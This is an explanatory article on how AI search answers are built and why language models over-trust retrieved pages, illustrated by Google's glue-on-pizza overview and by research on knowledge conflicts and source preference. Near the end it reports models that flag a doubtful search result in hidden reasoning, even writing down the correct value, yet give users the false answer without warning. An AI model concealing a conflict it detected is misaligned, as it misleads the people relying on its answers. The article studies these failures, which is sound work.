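# Why language models trust retrieved text too readily, and how far people and software can filter their answers

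## What happens between a question and an AI search answer?

An AI search answer is a reply that a language model writes from web pages fetched for the question. Engineers train a language model to continue passages from a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary list of links, are AI search answers and have more than a billion users, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). ChatGPT search, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini app work the same way. Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 5,000 real users' queries through Google in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5 percent of them (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026).

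AI search tools fetch web pages because what a model learns in training is limited. That knowledge stops at the date of the training data and is thin on little-discussed subjects, and retraining takes weeks or months. When a question falls outside that knowledge, the model can still produce a fluent, false sentence. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents related to a question and having the model answer from them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), deciding on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, found that this technique reduces such fabrications and lets a model use recent facts. But the answer's accuracy then depends on which pages the model relies on, and on whether software or a human reader can catch it relying on the wrong one.

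### The glue

In May 2024, shortly after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". One of the remedies in the overview was to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". According to the journalist Frank Landymore in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*, readers soon found the likely origin, an eleven-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit, in a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The comment had eight upvotes and was almost certainly a joke. The top comment in the same thread gave a sensible explanation, too much sauce, but the overview left it out.

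The comment is linked to the answer by their matching wording, but Google acknowledged in *AI Overviews*, a blog post on the affair, that some overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", and gave the glue as its example. Nobody had planted the comment to fool a machine, because, as The Daily Dot pointed out, it was far too old.

Google's post does not describe each step of that search. Product documentation and court testimony, mostly from 2025 and 2026, describe how such searches generally work.

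### From the question to a list of pages

An AI search tool first rewrites the question. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT search typically turns it into one or more targeted queries. A researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 may trigger a search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", followed by narrower searches once the first results are in. Google calls sending out several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its example for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". At this stage, the system has no pages whose reliability it could assess. The rewritten query can lose the user's purpose and any doubt in the original wording, but it keeps false premises. If someone asks for the right amount of glue, the system will search for amounts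 of glue even when none should be used.

Search and ranking come next, and this is where most of the assessment of reliability takes place. The best public description of Google's ranking is a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google computes more than 100 raw signals. One group feeds a measure of a page's quality, called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), and PageRank, Google's old measure based on links between pages, is still among its ingredients. Another signal, Navboost, records how often users click on a given page for a given query. The engineer described top-level signals as weighted sums of logarithms of raw ones:

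signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

Google then combines the signals into one score, which determines the order of the results. In such a score, a high value for one signal can make up for a low value for another, so a page that fits the query extremely well can outrank a more reliable page that fits it less well. A page's position doesn't show whether it ranked high for relevance or for reliability. This problem is older than language models. According to the same notes, Google once reportedly put a Holocaust denier at the top for the query "did the Holocaust occur", and engineers had to change the system so that reliable pages came first.

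A high rank also means only that a page is better than the others available, and for some queries there are very few. Google calls this a data void. Before May 2024, almost nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" and hardly anyone had written about it seriously, so a satirical article came up and an AI overview recommended eating rocks for their minerals.

Some products use a faster, rougher search. Google's Gemini app, for example, uses FastSearch, which is built around a signal called RankEmbed. RankEmbed turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, q and d, that are close together when the meanings are similar, and compares them by their dot product, q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …. It is very fast and does well on common queries, but according to the engineer's notes, it can give poor results on rare ones. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that FastSearch retrieves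 fewer documents than ordinary Google Search and produces lower-quality results.

AI Overviews may not share that weakness. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports a Google engineer's explanation that they use the normal retrieval and ranking, with a few fan-out queries added. Yet the resulting pages differ considerably from the ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between the two lists, which is the number of pages in both divided by the number in either. With about nine pages in each list, that is roughly three in common. The overviews also drew less on popular, government and educational sites. The extra queries, each with its own top results, might explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the quality checks behind Google's ordinary results do not fully carry over to the overviews.

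The Reddit thread was an excellent match for the pizza query. Its title nearly paraphrases what the user typed, and a relevance measure gives no basis for ranking a joke lower when it is on the right subject.

### From the pages to the answer

A model receives a web page as text cut from the page, with a few labels attached. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who use the Claude models, lists the contents of a search result as the address, the title, the content, and a "page age", which is the date of the last update. There is no field for the author or for reliability. The date can also mislead, since an old comment may appear on a page that changed last week. In newer versions, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results by relevance before they reach the model. Developers can judge reliability in advance, for whole sites, by limiting searches to an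 approved list or blocking particular sites. When developers pass in their own documents, even the web address may be missing, since according to Anthropic the source field takes an address or any other identifier.

Sometimes another model has already rewritten the text. RESONEO's *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026) examined Web Guide, an experimental Google results page that groups links by theme, and found a machine-written summary for every document the system had read. In one capture, for the query "what is a sd card", Google's own counter showed 21 results analysed and 12 selected for display. A single query is thin evidence, and RESONEO distributes the browser tool that made the capture, but the example illustrates how a system can summarise pages and leave some out without the user seeing it.

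On Reddit, a visitor to the pizza thread could have judged the comment by its author's obscene username, its few votes, the better answer at the top, and the general tone of the site. Google has not said which of these cues reached its model. Some may have come through as stray words in the text, but without the layout that shows a human reader what they mean.

The instructions, the question and the retrieved pages all go into the model's context, the single sequence of text it works from when it answers. The model then produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. A page's claim enters the context in the same form as an established fact would. A witness who described Microsoft's chatbot to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that such products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the search directly affects the quality of the answer.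 That may not hold fully for every model, because a model may have learned in training that some sites are better than others, or what a joke sounds like. But no separate component has to apply that knowledge before the answer goes out.

Training can make a model more or less ready to trust retrieved text. For AI Mode, its conversational search product, Google described a method that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and also "backed up by inputs". These aims agree when the retrieved page is accurate, but they conflict on the pizza thread, where a recommendation to use glue would be backed up by the input and still be wrong.

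The written answer removes the remaining signs of where its text came from, except for the citation, a link beside the text. A stranger's joke about glue became an item in a list of kitchen tips, in the same tone as the rest. Anthropic's tool adds up to 150 characters of the cited passage. Readers can use a citation to check citation support, that is, whether the cited page says what the answer attributes to it. A May 2026 study, reported by Popular Science, found support missing in 11 percent of AI Overview results. The glue advice would have passed this check because the joke did appear on the cited page.

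### Four faults

An AI search answer can be wrong in several ways. The model can invent a claim that no page contains, which is what people usually mean by hallucination. It can misreport a good page or faithfully repeat a bad one. It can also follow instructions that someone hid in a page, a security problem that has its own research literature.

The overview that recommended glue accurately repeated a real comment. Calling this a failure of belief is shorthand for saying that the model presented the page's claim as true when it should not have. Google defended its product on this ground, writing that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language-model products might, and that the answer about rocks "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. Both points can be right, but the user still gets bad advice, and a check that compares answers with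 their sources will score such an answer as correct. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). He identified the right fault, although two answers cannot establish such a general claim and the models have changed since.

In June 2024, Colin McMillen, a developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got the advice again, this time with news articles about the original blunder as its source. The articles accurately reported the glue as a mistake, but the overview repeated the recipe without saying it was wrong. Unlike the original blunder, this error came from misreporting accurate pages. 9to5Google noted that the surrounding text had made it clear the information was wrong. By the time its reporter tried the query, Google seemed to have switched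 the overview off.

To fix the original problem, Google limited satire and humour in its overviews, cut back on user-generated content (pages that members of the public can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and wikis) where it might mislead, and stopped showing overviews for nonsensical queries. These measures affect whether the model answers and which pages it receives, but none of the fixes that Google listed changes how the model weighs a page once it has it. Cutting back on user-generated content can also exclude useful information, since Google itself describes forums as often a great source of first-hand information.

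### What it would mean to trust a page the right amount

Source credibility is how much reason a claim's origin, apart from its content or style, gives to believe it. The idea comes from communication research. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to different sources, and found that more readers adopted an article's view when they thought the source was trustworthy. This finding is about persuasion, and readers can trust the wrong source. In 1999 B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng, writing about the credibility of computers, distinguished several grounds for trust. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that a government office is careful and an anonymous forum is not. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report, such as a prize or a recommendation.

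Both have rough counterparts in the search system. Links from other pages act as a form of reputation, so advertisers, as Google's engineer recalled, once built large sites full of useless content to exploit a signal that counted links. A site's name can support a presumption that its text is reliable, as long as the name reaches the model and the site deserves that trust. In the case of the rocks, a company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its website, so anyone who judged by the kind of site alone would have mistaken a joke about eating rocks for a statement by geologists.

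How much should a page of known quality move an opinion? Say a claim starts out 10 percent likely. A certain page would carry the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and 90 of those appear on the page. The other 900 are false, and 270 of them appear there too. So a reader meets 360 of these claims on the page, and 90 of the 360, or 25 percent, are true. In odds, the same calculation is

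1/9 × (0.9 / 0.3) = 1/3,

and odds of one to three are a probability of 25 percent. The page is real evidence, and the claim is still probably false. A model trusts the page too readily if its answer presents the claim with more confidence than that. Language models need not carry out any such sum internally. It is a standard to hold their answers against.

A model can overshoot by overestimating how reliable the page is. If it in effect treats the page as one that would carry only 1 percent of false claims, the ratio in the brackets rises from 3 to 90 and the probability that the claim is true comes out at 91 percent. If the page really is that reliable, 91 percent is correct, and a model that stayed at 25 percent would underestimate the probability.

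Another way is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three pages carry the claim, and the model takes them for three independent witnesses. The odds become

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

or 75 percent. But if two of the pages merely copied the first, and would have copied it whether it was true or false, they add nothing and the answer is still 25. On the web this is an ordinary situation, and experiments have found that models do favour text that is repeated in their context. By June 2024 the glue recipe stood on a string of news sites, every instance of it descended from one comment with eight upvotes.

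Double counting does not explain the original answer, though. Anyone who cooks would put the probability that glue belongs in pizza sauce far below 10 percent. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, treating three copies as independent raises it to about 27 in 10,000. To get from there to plainly recommending glue, a model has to treat a forum comment as nearly infallible or give almost no weight to what it learned about glue in training.

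## When a page contradicts what a model learned, which does it follow, and why?

The glue recipe contradicts the model's learned knowledge, meaning what it can output without retrieving any text. This is one kind of knowledge conflict, and researchers create such conflicts on purpose to see which source the model follows.

In the standard experiment, researchers ask the model a question without any documents and keep the question only if the model gets it right. They then take a document that contains the answer, replace the answer with a wrong one, put the document into the model's context and ask again. They measure the share of questions on which the model switches to the wrong answer. Since the model answered these questions correctly without the document, it doesn't switch out of ignorance.

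A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on this test, but it would be useless for questions about anything that happened after its training. A fair test therefore also needs cases where the document is right and the model is wrong. The instructions matter too, because if the user tells the model to answer only from the document, the altered answer is what the user asked for.

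### Stubborn models, then gullible ones

The early results pointed the other way from the glue. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They scored their models, which they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage, with a memorization ratio:

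M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer after the change, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, and there were many. Models trained on a general set of questions returned to the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles up to 75 percent. Larger models did so more often. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

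Longpre and colleagues saw relying on training over the passage as a fault to fix. They wanted models to answer from the passage, because what a model learned in training becomes outdated when the facts change.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were just badly made. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a sentence in which London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., but it may have been reacting to the clumsy edit, because the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch around each wrong answer. One of these makes a place called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, gives it a royal palace and several museums, and cites the French government's website as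 proof.

When given two fluent passages that contradicted its learned answer and none that supported it, GPT-4 kept that answer only 8.9 percent of the time and ChatGPT 3.7 percent, by the same ratio that Longpre and colleagues used. The same models had mostly kept their answers when shown the crude swaps, so the quality of the writing explains the reversal better than any difference between old and new models does. Not every switch was a mistake, because Xie and colleagues also included questions that a model had answered wrongly, and for those the contradicting passage could be correct.

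When GPT-4 saw one passage for its learned answer and one against, it went back to the learned answer about 65 percent of the time. (Who published each page and how often a claim appears also matter when pages disagree, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found.)

A year later, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) became the first of these tests to measure both how often models adopt a wrong answer from a page and how often they keep their own wrong answer when the page is right. It collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. It then altered the answers by degrees, from slightly off to absurd, and tested six models. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the page's wrong answer 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. The six models kept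 their own wrong answer in just 4 to 7 percent of cases where the page was right.

### What newer models do

All the models in those tests are now old, but their successors have improved little, if at all, on this.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on conflicts that were harder to dismiss. They took advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without help. For each question, another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong option. The five models mostly chose the article's answer, and did so more often than on two older sets of questions. They followed the article most often in psychology, perhaps because a wrong claim about psychology sounds less odd than one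 about, say, a capital city. GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini and the two freely downloadable models did.

The most extreme figures come from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. He put one bare sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film before asking who directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong name 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent.

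I would not read those numbers as the rate at which a search product gets fooled.

A user who types a statement and then asks about it may seem to want an answer that assumes the statement is true. Some of the 450 questions are also obscure, so a model may not know the answer and have nothing better to use than the statement. But on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects, four of the five models still followed the statement at least 94 percent of the time.

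*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a real AI search answer. It had 14 models answer 418 factual questions, and they could write their own web queries and search any number of times. Before the results reached the model, a program rewrote them so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For example, a model asked to name the German chancellor would get results naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. On questions that the models got right without searching, the altered results replaced the right answer 56.4 percent of the time on average. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a search.

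Yang and colleagues then ran a smaller set of the questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models abandoned a correct answer 33.3 to 40.0 percent of the time. The test is harsher than one that mixes a single bad page with several good ones, because each question had one fixed false answer and a second search could return it again. However, the models did not need to search to answer these questions.

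Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do somewhat better but still often give up correct answers after a search. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen model with and without this step. Adding it reduced the share of correct answers given up from 66.4 to 44.1 percent in the larger model and from 75.2 to 38.5 percent in the smaller one.

### What tips the balance

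Wu and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it dropped that answer for the page's version. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the words of its answer when it had no document. The strength of the effect varied a lot by subject. In the subject where it was strongest, ten more percentage points of confidence cut the rate of following the page by 4.5 points. Where it was weakest, the cut was about one point, so going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only about ten points.

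Jeripity Venkata used a fact's fame as a stand-in for a model's confidence in it, assuming that models have seen well-known facts more often in training. When he showed the models only the contradicting sentence, fame made little difference for four of the five. It did matter when he had the model answer the question first and then told it that a new source contradicted its answer. Llama 4 Maverick then switched to the source's answer on 84.6 percent of obscure facts and 53.8 percent of famous ones. Claude and GPT-5.5 switched about 85 and 84 percent of the time overall, down from nearly always when shown only the contradicting sentence.

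This fits what Xie and colleagues saw when they supplied a passage that supported the model's learned answer. In both cases, that answer was already written in the context. Learned knowledge may compete well with a page only when it also appears as text, though neither experiment tested this directly, and telling the model that a source "disagrees" also hints that it should be careful.

Across the six subjects in ClashEval, models were also less likely to adopt an altered answer the further it was from their own. One example is the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct dose was 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 without the page. When the page was altered to say 45, it answered 45. When the page said 300 or 3, it stayed with 20.

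Distance from what a model learned doesn't quite explain which false answers it adopts, however. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of false answer in their search results. Models adopted a real but wrong value, such as the former chancellor of Germany, 68.0 percent of the time. They adopted an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an implausible number or date 36.9 percent of the time. They adopted an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 12.6 percent of the time. An unfamiliar name is at least the right kind of answer, and a model can't easily rule out that it belongs to a real chancellor.

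This pattern is awkward for someone relying on the answer. A nurse would probably catch a dose that is ten times too high anyway, but she would want help catching one that is 50% too high.

The wording of the prompt can change the result more than either of these. ClashEval's strictest prompt told GPT-4 that it "MUST absolutely strictly adhere" to the document, while the loosest asked for "reasonable judgment" based on what the model already knew. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the page less, and its own confidence had more effect on its answer. In Jeripity Venkata's test, telling models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate of following the sentence from nearly 100 percent to between 6 and 71 percent, depending on the model.

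The instruction helps, but a model can't always follow it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge alone and placed a passage beside the question as a distraction. The model scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with it, 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. In the paper's example, a model believes that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one is a dance party. The lower scores mean that the passage influenced answers it was supposed to have no part in, but they don't always mean that the model said something false, because many of the questions have more than one defensible answer.

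### Why models defer to the page

The simplest explanation is that following the page usually gives a better answer. Retrieval would be pointless if the model rejected every new fact. GPT-4o answered 46.7 percent of the ClashEval questions correctly without a page and 94.1 percent with a correct one. On the recent news questions, its accuracy rose from 8.8 to 97.1 percent.

Those results allow a rough estimate of how bad the pages would have to be before retrieval did more harm than good. With a wrong page, GPT-4o held on to a correct answer 32.7 percent of the time, so it would end up right on about 0.467 × 0.327, or 15 percent, of all questions. If w is the share of wrong pages, retrieval is worth having as long as

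94.1 × (1 − w) + 15.3 × w > 46.7

and that holds until about 60 percent of the pages are wrong. The sum assumes that wrong pages turn up equally often for questions the model can and can't answer. Even so, a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to discourage deference. The benefit is well demonstrated. That developers made models deferential because of it is a guess, if a natural one.

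Training can make a model rely more on retrieved text. Longpre and colleagues took a model that tended to stick to its memorized answers and added altered passages to its training, with the altered answers marked as correct. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5 percent to 2.6 percent. The model also improved by about 4 to 7 percentage points on unaltered questions of an unfamiliar kind, so trusting the passage looked like a plain improvement. They also found that models trained on more relevant passages relied on them more. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise reports that the less often the retrieved passages contained the answer, the more the models relied on memory. If the passage nearly always contains the right answer during training, a model has no opportunity to learn when not to rely on it.

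It is harder to establish whether today's commercial models acquired the habit this way, because outsiders can't retrain them with and without such examples. Google rewards AI Mode for statements "backed up by inputs", which encourages the habit. Researchers often score models in a way that encourages it too. Longpre and colleagues counted "Taiwan" as the right answer to their question about the First World War because it was the answer in the passage, and a developer who optimised for that score would get a model that follows the passage.

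Prompts can also make models more likely to follow retrieved text. The standard prompt in ClashEval, "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question", follows templates from popular programming libraries with over 800,000 downloads. It doesn't obviously allow an answer that the context doesn't support. The experiments with stricter and looser wording show that the prompt's wording affects how closely models follow the context, at least in the laboratory. Without seeing a particular search product's prompt, we can't know how much it contributes to the product's overreliance on retrieved text.

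Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to do what users ask, is a less certain cause. It could increase deference if the model learns to treat whatever a user supplies as part of the request, or reduce it by making the model better at following a request to be critical. All five of Jeripity Venkata's models had gone through this training, so we can't tell from his near-100-percent rates how much it contributed.

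A simpler reason may also be that nothing in an ordinary system makes the model compare the page with the answer it would have given without it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes this with two probabilities. P(a | q) is the chance that the model gives answer a to question q on its own, and P(a | q, c) is the chance that it does so when also given the retrieved text c. A search product generates its answer from the second. Unless someone adds a step to compute the first, the system can't detect a large gap between the two. This explanation describes how such systems are built and is not an experimental finding about what happens inside the model.

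### Inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the conflict in the model's machinery, in parts called attention heads. A model processes its context in layers, and each layer contains many heads. When the model is about to produce the next word, a head gives every earlier position in the text a score s, depending on how well it matches what the head is looking for, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

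w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …)

The head then collects information from all those positions in proportion to their weights and passes it on. Suppose the context contains a sentence naming a film's director, and the model has written "The director is". A head that puts most of its weight on the name in that sentence makes the name more likely to be the next word. Other heads pick up the film's title and help call up what the model learned about the film in training.

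Zhuoran Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that some attention heads mostly use information in the prompt, while others mostly use what the model learned in training. According to a summary by Sun and colleagues, Jin's team called these context heads and memory heads, and proposed switching off or altering particular heads to change which source the model follows. If altering a head changes the answer, the head helps cause that answer and isn't just active at the same time. Jeripity Venkata cautions that a head can do both jobs, so the labels describe only its main function.

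He also describes research on the opposite failure. Some heads attend to the right words in the document but don't retain them while the model writes. The feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time and hold much of the learned knowledge, then replace the document's version with the learned one.

All this helps to locate where in the model the choice happens, but it doesn't explain why training left the context heads dominant when a passage is fluent but false. A head that copies a name from the context would presumably copy it just as well from a joke on Reddit as from an encyclopedia.

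### When the page is right and the model is wrong

Models can also fail by keeping a wrong answer when the retrieved page is correct. This failure gets less attention now than it did in 2021, partly because the measured rates are low. In ClashEval, models made this error in 4 to 7 percent of cases, while they replaced a correct answer with a page's wrong one in 31 to 63 percent.

That comparison may exaggerate the problem of following wrong pages, because most pages may be right in practice. Of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o can answer 467 alone. If 10 percent of the retrieved pages are wrong, about 47 of those 467 questions come with a wrong page, and GPT-4o gets 60.8 percent of them wrong, or roughly 28. About 480 of the other 533 come with a correct page, and it keeps its own wrong answer in 4.1 percent of those, or roughly 20. The two kinds of mistake are then close in number. If few enough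 pages were wrong, keeping its own wrong answer would be the bigger problem.

A model's resistance to a contradicting text tends to matter most when a fact has changed, because people then need the model to accept the newer page. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact being changeable or disputed was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist such a text, stronger than the subject's popularity. Yang and colleagues' search agents, however, adopted altered answers more readily for fast-changing facts than for settled ones. The two studies used different models and measures, and a search agent may be less sure of a fact that changes quickly, so it's unclear which result would hold for a given product.

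Sun and colleagues found that a current model still relied on its learned knowledge when they reversed their instructions and told it to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the two agreed. They saw the same behavior when they used GPT-4o to grade answers. One answer faithfully repeated a passage that advised people with toothache to sand down the tooth and apply motor oil. The task required only that the answer follow the passage, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

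The grading counted that as a mistake, but a person with toothache would be glad of it. The same model can follow a passage too closely in one setting and not closely enough in another, so making models rely less on passages in every setting would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### Following the page without mentioning the conflict

A model could give the page's answer and add that it had learned something different, which would give the reader a reason to check. Luo and colleagues argue that models should do this, and they measured how often it happens. All of their multiple-choice prompts contained a conflict, and about a third of the responses pointed it out. GPT-5.4 did so most often.

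In some cases, models detect the conflict but don't tell the user. Gemini and the two freely downloadable models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. Yang and colleagues found similar cases among their search agents. A model would flag a search result as doubtful, even write down the correct value, and then give the user the false one without a warning.

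Models that flagged the conflict in their explanation were much more likely to keep the correct answer. That doesn't prove that flagging helps, since a model that already leans towards its own answer may be more likely to flag the conflict. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a faulty document, GPT-5.4 tended to write the text and correct the error, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

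## What makes one page more convincing to a model than another?

A search usually returns several pages, which can contradict the model or one another. The pizza thread, for example, contained both the glue joke and a sensible answer. Researchers study such conflicts by giving a model two texts with opposite answers, changing one feature of a text, and counting how often the model's answer changes. They say a model "prefers" a page, or finds it convincing, when its answers agree with that page more often than with the competing one.

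### Matching the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for both sides of each question and had two models label each page as answering yes or no. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. They tested LLaMA-2, an early open model from Meta, on 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

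The model saw one yes-passage and one no-passage at a time and had to answer yes or no. A passage's win-rate is

win-rate = answers that agree with the passage / all comparisons involving it

Suppose a passage that links aspartame to cancer is paired with each of five passages that deny the link. The model is given each pair twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour a text for where it appears. If the model answers yes when asked about the link in 7 of the 10 runs, the passage has a win-rate of 70 percent.

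Passages closer in meaning to the question won clearly more often in every model except GPT-4. Being easier to read or having a more varied vocabulary made no difference.

Similar passages might differ in other ways too, so the researchers also had a model edit the yes-passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with that control, adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone left the win-rate unchanged or lowered it. Starting the passage with "The following text is about the question:" and then the question raised the win-rate substantially. Adding keywords or one sentence that stated the passage's answer outright also raised it substantially.

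A label that repeats the question is no evidence that a page is true, because anyone can put it on a false page as easily as on a true one. The ratio in the odds calculation is therefore 1, and the odds should not change.

Favouring relevant passages is often sensible, though. For the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, one passage said that Old World species do, and another listed the parts of the United States where coral snakes live. Only the first answers the question. The sentence that stated the answer outright may also have worked just by making the passage easier to interpret. *From Search to Decision*, a 2026 survey of how models look for information, distinguishes whether a passage supports a claim from whether the passage is reliable. The edits that worked in this experiment made passages clearer or more relevant without making them more reliable.

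In a search product, relevance then counts twice, first when the search engine ranks the pages and again when the model weighs them. A Reddit thread whose title nearly repeats the query would have an advantage at both stages. Wan and colleagues had discarded passages that matched the question poorly, so they found the effect of relevance among passages that were all on the subject.

The models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4, probably the strongest of them, was the exception on similarity. The comparison with human readers comes from older studies of how people judge websites, so nobody knows how people would have judged these passages. Wan and colleagues also removed the web addresses and publication dates, and they told the models to "use only the information in the above text". This left the models little else to judge by, since they couldn't favour Reuters over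 an anonymous blog without knowing which passage came from which.

### Who is speaking

Schuster and colleagues included information about sources when they tested 13 downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The test facts were about fictional people, buildings and organisations, so the models had no learned answers to rely on. For each fact, the researchers created an equally plausible alternative, for example by moving a date of birth slightly. They presented both versions in each of the 7,440 pairs as plain tables so that writing style could not affect the result.

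The sources were fictional too, so that what a model had learned about a real newspaper could not affect the results. A table might come from the civil registry of an invented place, a newspaper called the Melvidra News Press, a private person with an ordinary name, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

The researchers first showed each pair without sources and recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A. They then added the sources and measured the change:

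source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52 percent without sources. When A comes from a government office and B from a social media account, the probability rises to 64 percent. The source preference is then 12 percentage points in favour of the government office. Subtracting the 52 percent separates the effect of the sources from the model's existing tendency to choose A. The final score is the average over all the pairs, in both orders.

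Every model favoured a table with a source over a table marked as having none. Government sources ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

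This resembles presumed credibility, but the effect can be quite weak. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, having a named source mattered far more than which source it was. It favoured a government office over an unsourced table by 29.6 points, but over a social media account by only 3.4.

When neither table has a source, there is no good reason to choose either answer, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3 percent. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half, at 59.4 percent. Larger models generally gave it a higher probability, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 gave it just 0.2 percent. Adding sources changed these figures little for most models, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order. A user who asks such a model about an unresolved disagreement will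 therefore usually get one side's answer.

### The same claim twice

Models stop following their usual ranking of sources when a low-ranked source's claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government office and social media accounts. They separately varied how many accounts backed the social media claim and how many times the table containing it appeared. The government's table always appeared once. The figures are the average shifts in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one account and one copy.

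| | Table shown once | Table shown twice |
|---|---|---|
| One account named | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named | 6.2 | 33.9 |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government's when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. They still favoured the government's claim when the table appeared once with two accounts named above it.

A second copy of the text moved the models' answers by about 28 to 30 points, while a second name moved them by only about 4 to 6. If the models were counting witnesses, a second copy from the same account would have changed nothing, because a person who makes the same statement twice is still one witness. A second account would have helped about equally whether it had its own table or shared one. A model may overlook a second name in a table's heading more easily than a whole second table, which could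 make the name's effect look too small. But that doesn't explain why repeating the text from one account could move the answer by 30 points.

The attention heads described in the previous section might explain this result, although the experiment didn't test this. If a head gives three tables equal scores, each table gets a third of the weight, so an answer that appears in two of them gets two-thirds. A second name above one table doesn't add another copy of the answer, so it wouldn't increase the answer's share.

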